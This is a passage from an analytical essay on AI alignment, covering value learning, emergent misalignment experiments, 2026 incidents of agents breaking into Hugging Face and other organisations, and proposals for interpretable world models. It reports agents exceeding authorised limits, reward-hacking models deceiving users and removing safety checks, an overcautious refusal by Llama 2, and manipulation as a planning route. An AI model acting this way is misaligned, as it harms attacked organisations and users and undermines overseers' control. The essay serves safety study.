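An older dispute was about whether a machine could learn the right concept at all. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that an AI learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and then value whatever it had learned to recognise. Yudkowsky replied in 2008 that such an AI might make tiny molecular smiley faces, which could fit its concept of happiness even though nobody was happy. He also argued that human value is fragile. If an AI had all our values except our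 dislike of boredom, for example, the best possible future by its values might be one perfect moment repeated for ever.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, answered that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but networks that learn from photographs hardly ever do. Grace looked at faces from a website that generates them and found almost none blatantly abnormal. A network that learned values from many examples might likewise get them slightly wrong without leaving any out. People's values already differ, she added, so a small error might be no worse than having somebody else's values shape the future.

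Jacob Cannell, who argued that the brain is a universal learning machine, reached a similar conclusion about Hibbard's proposal. He reasoned that deep learning can learn complicated concepts such as faces, so it might also learn a concept of happiness good enough to guide an AI. But the AI would need this concept well before it became superhuman, because learning human values later wouldn't change the goals it already had.

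Grace and Cannell make a good case that networks can learn complicated concepts from examples. But Yudkowsky's 2008 argument already allowed for an AI that made very realistic sculptures of human faces, and a realistic face is not happiness. People also can't reliably judge a whole future, though they can spot a bad face at a glance.

Choosing plans also differs from drawing faces because a face generator produces typical faces, while a planner looks for the plan with the highest score. Suppose a network scores plans correctly except for one in a million, which it wrongly scores above every good plan. If it compares 1,000 ordinary plans, there is a 0.1% chance that they include one of these mistakes. If it searches a billion plans, it will find about 1,000 mistakes and almost certainly choose one. The network's concept of a good plan is equally accurate in both cases, but the larger search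 makes it much more likely to choose a bad plan.

### Knowing what people value

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a capable AI will know what people value, but they doubt that it will care. People understand that evolution gave them sexual desire because it leads to reproduction, and they use contraception anyway. Similarly, an AI could understand its developers' aim without sharing it.

Matthew Barnett thinks this reply leaves something out. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he distinguishes between understanding human values, specifying them in a form that people can use, and caring about them. Yudkowsky once wrote about someone who asks a wish-granting machine to get their mother further from the centre of a burning building, and the machine throws her out of it. GPT-4, by contrast, generally does what people mean, and its answers about which outcomes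 are bad are about as good as an average person's. Barnett concludes that specifying human values has proved easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected, although he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about those values.

He seems to be right about everyday questions. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "human values" means. A language model can report what people say they value now, but Yudkowsky often means what people would want if they knew more and had thought for much longer. But he has also said he would settle in practice for an AI that doesn't kill everyone, which may not require such a refined concept.

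A concept can also fit every familiar case and go wrong in a new one. Before hospitals had ventilators, a person's heart and brain nearly always stopped at about the same time, so doctors seldom had to decide which one made someone alive. Ventilators could keep the heart beating after the brain had stopped, and people then had to work out what they had meant by "alive". A network trained only on the earlier cases could have learned to judge by either the heart or the brain. Current models make smaller mistakes of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares cite one in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When someone asked Llama 2, a language model from Meta, how best to gut a fish, it refused on the grounds that this wasn't ethical.

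A more capable system may also form concepts that people lack. Wentworth's own reasoning suggests this, because a network needs summaries only if it can't handle all the detail. A system that could handle much more detail might predict people's behaviour with finer distinctions than "happy" or "harmed", and a rule that refers to harm might then have no clear meaning for it. There is little direct evidence about this yet. The agreement between vision and language networks stopped rising as language models improved, possibly because better models have more unusual concepts, though there are several other possible explanations.

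### Insecure code and praise for dictators

Experiments on *emergent misalignment* give some evidence about whether models have a general concept of good behaviour and how firmly it guides them. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. When the training requests explained that the flawed code was for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as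 the code itself.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the result to wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect, but reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers did, even though a score conveys far less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model already had some representation of a bad character, which training only had to strengthen.

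They found a feature that fits this description and named it the "toxic persona". It responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the badly trained models behave better.

The damage was also easy to undo. When Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. The health advice improved the model's general behaviour but didn't fully remove the original fault, as the model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

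These results are encouraging for people who hope that networks learn human values, because they suggest that good behaviours go together and that a little training can strengthen many of them. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the original finding minor good news for the same reason. But they doubt that the model's concept of goodness is accurate enough for a superintelligence to pursue. The concept might put too much weight on social approval, for example. They also think the experiments show that the concept guides the model only weakly, since a little training can turn the model towards virtue or vice.

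Their second point is hard to dismiss, because 6,000 examples can cause the problem and 120 can reverse it. However, the effect is less dependable than the best-known experiments suggest. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that wrong advice gave a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, more than a 40% chance of a misaligned answer. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), incorrect advice produced almost no misalignment, while examples of an evil character produced a lot. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that when harmful examples were mixed with an equal amount of ordinary conversation, only one of six models became noticeably misaligned, at 18%.

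Researchers also disagree about whether a single concept of badness is responsible. Before any harmful training, Nadaf looked for the directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one in an open model with 14 billion weights. Blocking those directions throughout the harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and blocking random directions made no difference. But blocking Nadaf's directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. Nadaf also did not reproduce the contrast that Betley's team had found. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code with an educational purpose.

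Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how far 822 questions were from the harmful training data in the original model's representations. The closer a question was, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting the same harmful content in another format, such as code instead of advice, roughly halved the effect. The directions associated with bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

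The results from Li's team weaken both interpretations. If one concept of badness controlled all of a model's behaviour, those directions should have matched. Bad behaviour seems to spread mainly to situations that resemble the training data, and good behaviour may do the same. That makes a small fault less likely to corrupt a whole model, but it also makes teaching a model to behave well in familiar situations less likely to protect people in very different ones.

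The training data in most of these experiments are artificial too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that documents written by people didn't reliably cause the effect, whereas artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did. A more realistic worry is that models learn to cheat during reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to get round the tests for programming tasks were more likely to deceive users and to remove safety checks that got in their way. These models scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment, so a developer who relied on it would have missed this behaviour.

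### Agents that exceeded their limits

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour, published in August, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test was scoring them, rather than to steal the answers.

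The agents may have failed to recognise that the company was off limits, or they may have thought it was part of the test. Or they may have understood the limit but cared more about their score. This last explanation is plausible because their interest in the scoring resembles the cheating that reinforcement learning can encourage. But an agent could also pursue a high score while misjudging what the rules allowed. Stronger evidence would be reasoning in which an agent mentioned the limit before breaking it, or attacks that continued after someone clearly restated it.

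Misunderstanding seems more likely in some other cases. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) describes breaches of real organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly. A model allowed to attack practice targets may not be able to tell that a set-up mistake has connected it to a real one.

OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope people had authorised. If it sometimes kept to its limits, it could probably recognise them at least some of the time. It may have learned the rule but not always followed it, or it may have recognised the rule only in familiar situations.

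TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested two models in simulation. An early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. If misunderstanding were the main cause of these attacks, you would expect fewer from the more capable model. However, the figures count only completed attacks, and the weaker model may have tried just as often and failed.

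On balance, the incidents suggest that understanding people's wishes isn't enough to make a system respect them. They aren't evidence that the agents were hostile to people, since pursuing a better score would explain much of what they did. If an agent misunderstood its limits, clearer instructions and better concepts should help, but if it understood them, developers have to change what it tries to achieve. Until developers know which it was, they need restrictions that work in either case.

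### How much time there is to prepare

If present methods are enough for general intelligence, developers can reach it with money and engineering, without a new discovery. That leaves less time to learn how to make a system act on the right concepts, perhaps only a few years if the shorter forecasts are right. Some of this research is slow. For example, Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025, and in August 2026 researchers still disagreed about whether a bad character or similarity to the training data explained it, even though they could produce it cheaply in small models.

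A familiar path also has advantages. Research on today's networks is more likely to apply to the systems that matter, whereas a breakthrough might produce something so different that researchers would have to start again. A breakthrough could also come suddenly, when developers already had enough computing power to use it on a huge scale.

The order in which AI gains abilities also matters. Barnett quotes one of Yudkowsky's colleagues, who admits that neither of them expected AI to become so good with language before it could match people at science. Because language came first, people can question systems about human values, and test how well those values guide them, before the systems are capable enough to be very dangerous. This meets part of Cannell's condition, as long as people use the time to run such tests.

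Wentworth would use it to align one system of roughly human ability and have that system help find better methods. He worries that nobody could be sure the first system was aligned, and that a system that had learned to look good to people might design a successor that was even better at it. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes seriously the danger that strange motives will lead to disaster in unfamiliar situations, but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for systems at this intermediate level that could help people with safety research.

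### If the path falls short

People who think present methods will never produce general intelligence can argue that the main danger is misplaced trust. A system that speaks fluently about medicine or law may seem to understand more than it does, so people may rely on it in cases it can't handle. The hospital in the earlier example would make this mistake if it let a system that only predicts recovery decide whom to treat.

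Checking a few results may not reveal the problem. Suppose a system decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets ten unusual ones wrong. A reviewer who checks 20 claims at random has about an 82% chance of finding no mistakes, and could easily conclude that the rest don't need checking. People with unusual claims would then bear nearly all the harm.

A model's statements about its values are also a poor guide to how it will act. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that ChatGPT will explain that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, but has encouraged such delusions itself. This can harm users who trust the system to act on what it says, even if they don't believe it is generally intelligent.

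The argument for worrying mainly about trust was stronger when models only answered questions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did harm through their own actions, although nobody has established that they were generally intelligent. OpenAI had also relied on isolation that failed, so misplaced trust and agents exceeding their limits both contributed to the incident.

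## Whether a structured world model would be safer

If people could read what an AI system believed about the world, they could tell more easily whether it had misunderstood a limit or ignored one. A system that only made predictions would need fewer such limits, because it wouldn't act. Four proposals pursue one or both of these ideas, all with a world model at their centre. They differ in what people write by hand, what the machine learns and who acts.

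### Four designs

Johannes Mayer, in *Goal*, wants researchers to write the algorithms of intelligence themselves instead of letting gradient descent find them. One algorithm would build a world model from data, and others would use the model to predict and plan. Only the world model would change while the system ran, which should make the system easier to reason about. Mayer would give the system one narrow task, such as uploading a human mind to a computer, that could reduce the danger from other AI. The work is at an early stage. His project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, is about how a system could pick out useful concepts, such as "tree", from the state of a world, and useful actions, such as "grab object", from how one state changes into the next.

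In *Research Agenda*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) proposes building a world model with no planner attached, which people would study like a textbook to learn, for example, how to enhance human intelligence or align an AI. The model would be the shortest possible description of a large body of data, written in a language people can read, such as Python. The shortest description contains no repetition, so it would state once what all dogs have in common and then list how individual dogs differ. That should produce a hierarchy that people can explore from the top down.

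The length limit is also meant to keep neural networks out of the description. A network with a million 16-bit weights takes up 2 megabytes, while a hundred lines of Python take up a few kilobytes. If the two predict equally well, the compressor will output the Python. This assumes that a short program exists, which depends on the world dividing into natural abstractions.

Ruthenis splits the work into three problems. The first is to find high-level things in low-level data, such as a cell in data about its molecules. The second is to recognise the same thing when its details change, such as a newspaper's front page, which covers different events each day. Each of these seems to require the other, so the third is to sort raw data into examples that let the process start. In 2025 he had only preliminary ideas about how to do that. In a later update he gave himself a 50% chance of completing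 the theory within 2027 and an 80% chance by the end of 2028. Turning the theory into an efficient program might need another insight as big as deep learning, though he doesn't expect that.

On the project's funding page, *Synthesizing Standalone World Models*, Thomas Larsen writes that he gave $40,000 even though he thought the agenda would probably not matter, because it was cheap, neglected and important if it worked. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $50,000 in 2026.

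Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed *Scientist AI* in 2025. One part of it generates theories that might explain the data and estimates how probable each one is. Another part answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

Scientist AI would have no goals and take no actions. Researchers could use it to explain their results, or developers could use it to screen actions proposed by another AI. Suppose a theory with a 99% probability of being true gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and a rival theory with a 1% probability gives it a 50% chance. The average, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is about 0.6%, so a guard that blocks anything above 1% would allow the action. Bengio and other colleagues had earlier studied a more cautious rule, based on the most worrying theory that is still plausible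 given the data. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop Scientist AI, and in 2026 he still described it as a research direction.

The plan for *guaranteed safe AI*, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Bengio and many others published in 2024, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect the world. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that, according to the world model, the AI's actions will meet the specification. The AI that proposes the actions can be an ordinary neural network, because the verifier checks the proof instead of the network's reasoning. The paper presented a framework and a research agenda, not a guarantee for any general-purpose system. The British research agency ARIA has funded work on the plan through its Safeguarded AI programme.

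### Taking the labels off

All of these designs need a source of facts, and Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argued to Mayer that both options have problems. If programmers have to type in every fact, down to the colour of tyres, the system is impractical. If an algorithm learns the facts, the result will be an enormous structure full of entries like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36". The system's goals will then refer to entries that nobody can identify, and nobody will know how those goals apply in new situations.

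Mayer chose the learning algorithm. He replied that even unlabelled entries would be progress, since people don't yet know what the internal structure of neural networks is. He also thought that general rules could make a learned model easier to read, just as programs are easier to follow when programmers avoid commands that jump from one place in the code to another. He pointed out that every way of building an intelligent system faces the same problem. Byrnes answered that this is a reason to solve the problem before building any of them. His logic is hard to fault, but it helps less in choosing between approaches if other people will build something anyway.

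John Wentworth had already argued that logic, probability and causal models are no easier to interpret than networks. For example, a diagram might show that the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, and that both of those make the pavement wet. If you replace "rain", "sprinkler" and the other names with random strings, the mathematics stays the same, but a reader can no longer tell what the diagram is about. The same equations could describe how room temperature and exercise affect sleep. In Wentworth's view, interpreting a model means connecting its parts to things in the world, and the names only make it look as though somebody has done that. Checking whether a node called "tree" really tracks trees takes the same work as checking what a unit in a network tracks. The hospital's records show how a name can mislead, since the column marked "severe" could have recorded a complication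 of the treatment.

Mayer called Wentworth's conclusion "totally wrong" and offered a counterexample from modular arithmetic, which works like a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. A programmer would add the numbers, divide by 12 and keep the remainder. Networks trained on such sums have learned to use waves instead, choosing the answer c that makes

cos(2π(a + b − c)/12)

as large as possible. For 9 and 5 that is c = 2, where the cosine is 1. Both methods are correct, but the one with waves is harder to follow, even if somebody writes it out in Python.

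Byrnes replied that the programmer's version is easy to understand because it contains no unlabelled parameters, and that no system without them could cope with the real world. He proposed a fairer comparison, between an image network with 100 million weights and a program of 5 million lines with a million meaningless variable names. The program is easier to understand, but not by much. Mayer suggested that some readable image classifiers might need only a few hundred lines. Byrnes thought this was impossible for anything like human vision, because people recognise tens of thousands of kinds of object.

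Mayer's example shows that the form of a program matters, so Wentworth's claim is too strong if it means that all forms are equally readable. Byrnes is more convincing about large systems. But with an explicit design, people would know the procedure that uses the entries, an advantage his comparison leaves out. Interpretability researchers have nearly the opposite problem with J-space, where they can read words but little of the procedure that connects them. Researchers who know the procedure know where to look and can rule out some kinds of hidden computation, but that knowledge isn't enough to work out what entry 92852384 stands for.

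Ruthenis thinks he can avoid the unlabelled mess because each concept in his model would have a short definition in terms of simpler ones. A reader could pick any concept and trace its definitions back to plain Python. One commenter objected that powerful predictors have to be complex, according to a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg. Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is also too complex for anyone to hold in their head, yet people can use it because they can read one article at a time. This is a good answer to the theorem, which limits how short a model can be but not how well people can organise it. But the reply doesn't show that a compressed model of the world would be organised like Wikipedia. The most compact programs are often hard to read, and Ruthenis expects some of this difficulty.

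*Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* argues that gentle pressure on a network to learn simple, readable structure hardly changes it, while enough pressure to be useful can make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. Ruthenis would therefore require only the finished model to be symbolic and let the learning process take any form. On paper, this avoids the inefficiency, but it leaves open how to do the learning. A researcher who works on getting machines to write programs from data told him the agenda seemed to need a revolution in that field. Ruthenis compared this to telling the inventor of the car that going fast would require a revolution in horse-breeding. The researcher answered that people in the field already used neural methods and hierarchical representations, and asked what Ruthenis had that they lacked, which Ruthenis chose to answer privately.

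### Advising and manipulating

Byrnes argued that even if people could read every entry in a structured world model, this wouldn't settle the most important safety questions. An AI that advises someone and one that manipulates them may both predict how the person will react to each sentence. A clever solution to a task and a way of cheating on it can both be plans nobody expected. Byrnes told Mayer that learning whether a system stores its knowledge as a graph or in a network's attention layers wouldn't help people make either distinction.

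Mayer agreed that many low-level details don't matter, but thought that knowing how a system stores its concepts would let people control which ones it uses. An algorithm could work out the smallest set of concepts needed for a task and give the planner only those. Even if the system's world model included human psychology, a planner designing a solar cell might get only concepts such as light and silicon, so it couldn't plan to manipulate anyone.

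Byrnes described a different outcome for the same example. The best way to produce a better solar cell includes getting money, equipment and staff, and manipulating people can help with that. The task might therefore need the concept of human psychology, and removing it by hand would mean finding it among the unlabelled entries. Leaving people out of the training data causes other problems. A separate module for people wouldn't stop the rest of the model from learning about them too, since an algorithm that can discover cars can also discover drivers.

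Who is right depends on how people define the task. Mayer's filter could work if the system only has to find an arrangement of materials that scores well in a physics simulator, because concepts about people add nothing there. But if its job is to get better solar cells made, those concepts are useful and the filter would keep them. So the idea looks reasonable for narrow technical problems, if somebody can build the filter, but it would do little for an assistant whose work is dealing with people.

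Mayer also suggested limiting how far ahead the system searches. Someone who understands a search algorithm knows what a limit of three steps means, whereas nobody understands as well what happens when a neural network gets less computing time. Byrnes objected that nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan takes, or whether it takes more than the intended plan. Lying to a funder might take one step, while honestly improving a solar cell might take forty. Byrnes is right that a depth limit doesn't separate safe plans from harmful ones, but it does limit how elaborate a plan can be. Mayer admitted that it wasn't a complete solution.

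The fixed algorithms also distinguish Mayer's plan from current practice less than he hoped. Byrnes pointed out that people already understand the rules by which present systems learn, and he expects the learned content to remain the problem whatever the rules are. He warned Mayer that hoping an understanding of intelligence would reveal an obvious way to prevent manipulation was like hoping string theory would reveal a perpetual motion machine. He didn't fully justify the comparison, because well-tested physical laws rule out perpetual motion, while his arguments for pessimism about alignment, though some are strong, lack that kind of support.

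### If the design works too well

Byrnes thinks Mayer's plan could do more harm if it succeeds than if it fails. An explicit design would narrow what the system has to search, so it might learn from far less data and need orders of magnitude less computing power. Byrnes believes a general intelligence could run on a single consumer graphics card. Many people could then build one, and no government could keep track of them all. Such a system might also improve so quickly that people would have little time to learn from mediocre versions. And it might lack two safety advantages of language models, which learn human concepts from human text and often write out their reasoning.

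Mayer answered that researchers should try extremely hard not to leak working code, and ideally shouldn't run it until they know how to steer it. He thought solving alignment first might be safer in a world that could coordinate, but would be too slow in this one. Secrecy could stop one team's code from spreading, but another team could still find the same algorithm. A team that used its system to carry out a dramatic task would also reveal that such an algorithm exists.

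The evidence about efficiency is mixed. PoE-World needed only a small amount of play, which supports Byrnes's expectation that structured systems need less data, but Rodionov's agents used more computation when they had to maintain a checked program. Rodionov added structure to a language model, though, while Mayer wants to replace the language model, so the result is weak evidence of how much computation Mayer's design would need. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents helps illustrate Byrnes's concern about warning. One company controlled those agents and could restrict them afterwards, which nobody could do if thousands of people ran equally capable agents at home.

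The two also disagreed about the order of research. Byrnes suggested assuming that the world model is a Bayesian network and working out how to make such a system safe. Bayesian networks are already well known, so this work would not advance anyone's capabilities. Mayer replied that trying to understand intelligence had given him ideas about alignment he wouldn't otherwise have had. Yet he conceded to another commenter that some safety problems reveal little about how to build an AI. His example was the stop-button problem, the difficulty of designing an AI that lets people switch it off. He thought a theoretical solution would help people build general intelligence much less than an algorithm that learns a world model of Minecraft would. This supports Byrnes's position, because it means researchers can do at least some of the safety work first.

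### What a proof covers

Mayer also expected an explicit program to be easier to prove things about than a network. Byrnes asked what anyone could prove that would help, since the real world isn't part of the formal system used for the proof. He noted that Dalrymple disagrees.

The hospital's table fitted two causal stories. Suppose the world model contains only the one in which severity comes before treatment and treatment helps, and the specification requires that treating everyone leads to more recoveries than treating no one. A verifier can then prove that treating everyone meets the specification. But if the other story is true, 58% recover with treatment and 70% without, so the hospital should stop giving the treatment even though the proof contains no error.

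Supporters of guaranteed safety know that a proof depends on its world model. One of their answers is to include uncertainty in the model and require the specification to hold under every plausible version. With both causal stories in the model, the verifier could not certify that treatment is better than no treatment. It could still certify that at least 57% of patients will recover if everyone is treated, because the figure is 58% even in the worse case. That guarantee would hold despite the mistake about severity, but it would also allow a policy that lowers the recovery rate by 12 percentage points compared with no treatment, so people would have to choose the specification carefully. This approach also protects them only if someone has included the true causal story in the model.

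Another answer is to keep comparing the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simple backup system when they diverge. This works well when errors show up early and the backup is safe, as might be true of a power grid or a factory. It would be less useful against an AI that could do irreversible harm with its first unexpected action. The specification is another difficulty, because a verifier can rule out manipulation only if somebody has defined manipulation mathematically.

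Byrnes's objection applies much less to proofs about the program itself. Ruthenis wants mathematical certainty that his algorithm will turn data into a world model and do nothing else, and Mayer wants to guarantee certain properties of any world model that his algorithm builds. Proving these claims about code doesn't require an accurate description of the world. Neither proof would show that the finished model is accurate or that people will use it well. Ruthenis also accepts that his proof may require the general theory of agents that he hoped to avoid.

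### A predictor in a loop

Removing the agent from a system helps only if nobody puts one back. Anyone who has a good predictor could do it in four steps:

1. List the available actions.
2. Ask the predictor how likely each one is to bring about the goal.
3. Take the action with the highest probability.
4. Observe the result and start again.

All the difficult knowledge is in the predictor. In an earlier essay, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis suggested that researchers might write a search algorithm by hand to run on an interpreted world model, and he expected the algorithm to be fairly simple. He saw this as a way to gain more control over an AI, but a simple algorithm would also help someone who wanted to build an agent for worse reasons.

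Developers have already turned language models from text predictors into agents. A commenter on *Research Agenda* cited this and asked how Ruthenis would stop the same happening to his work. Ruthenis planned to share the dangerous parts only with people who understood the risk and could keep quiet, and noted that companies manage to keep commercial secrets. The commenter replied that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have said something similar when they started, and Ruthenis said he was painfully aware of the precedents. He has no technical answer to this problem, so the safety of a readable predictor would depend on the people who held it.

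Bengio answers that a predictor could also protect people from agents. If others are going to build agents anyway, a Scientist AI could estimate the harm each proposed action might cause and block the dangerous ones. This is a sensible use, but such a guard has to predict at least some consequences that a capable agent has tried to hide. It also protects only people whose agents are connected to it, and someone who steals the predictor can run it in a loop without the guard.

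Some critics doubt that the agent can be left out. Byrnes told Ruthenis that there is an almost unlimited number of things to learn, including the mathematics of wrinkled shirts, so a system needs to want something in order to decide what is worth studying. Ruthenis replied that people could make that choice by selecting the data. They could also ask the model for new combinations of what it knows, much as you can imagine a triangular light bulb without having stored the idea. His reply is convincing where people already know which field matters, but weaker for inventions that depend on running an experiment, noticing something odd and deciding what to try next, because the human operator then has to decide what is worth pursuing at every step.

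An accurate world model would also have to represent agents, since people cause much of what happens. Another commenter worried that a simulated agent might realise it was in a simulation and try to influence the real world through the model's answers. Byrnes considers this risk very low in a system like Mayer's and would rather work on the obvious danger of a planner choosing a harmful plan. Ruthenis takes the risk more seriously. His simplest precaution is to train the model only on physics and biology, which might be enough for brain uploading or medical research. The commenter pointed out that biology includes agents too, and that people chose which observations to record. Even if the precaution works against simulated agents, it wouldn't stop someone from misusing an excellent model of biology to design a pathogen.
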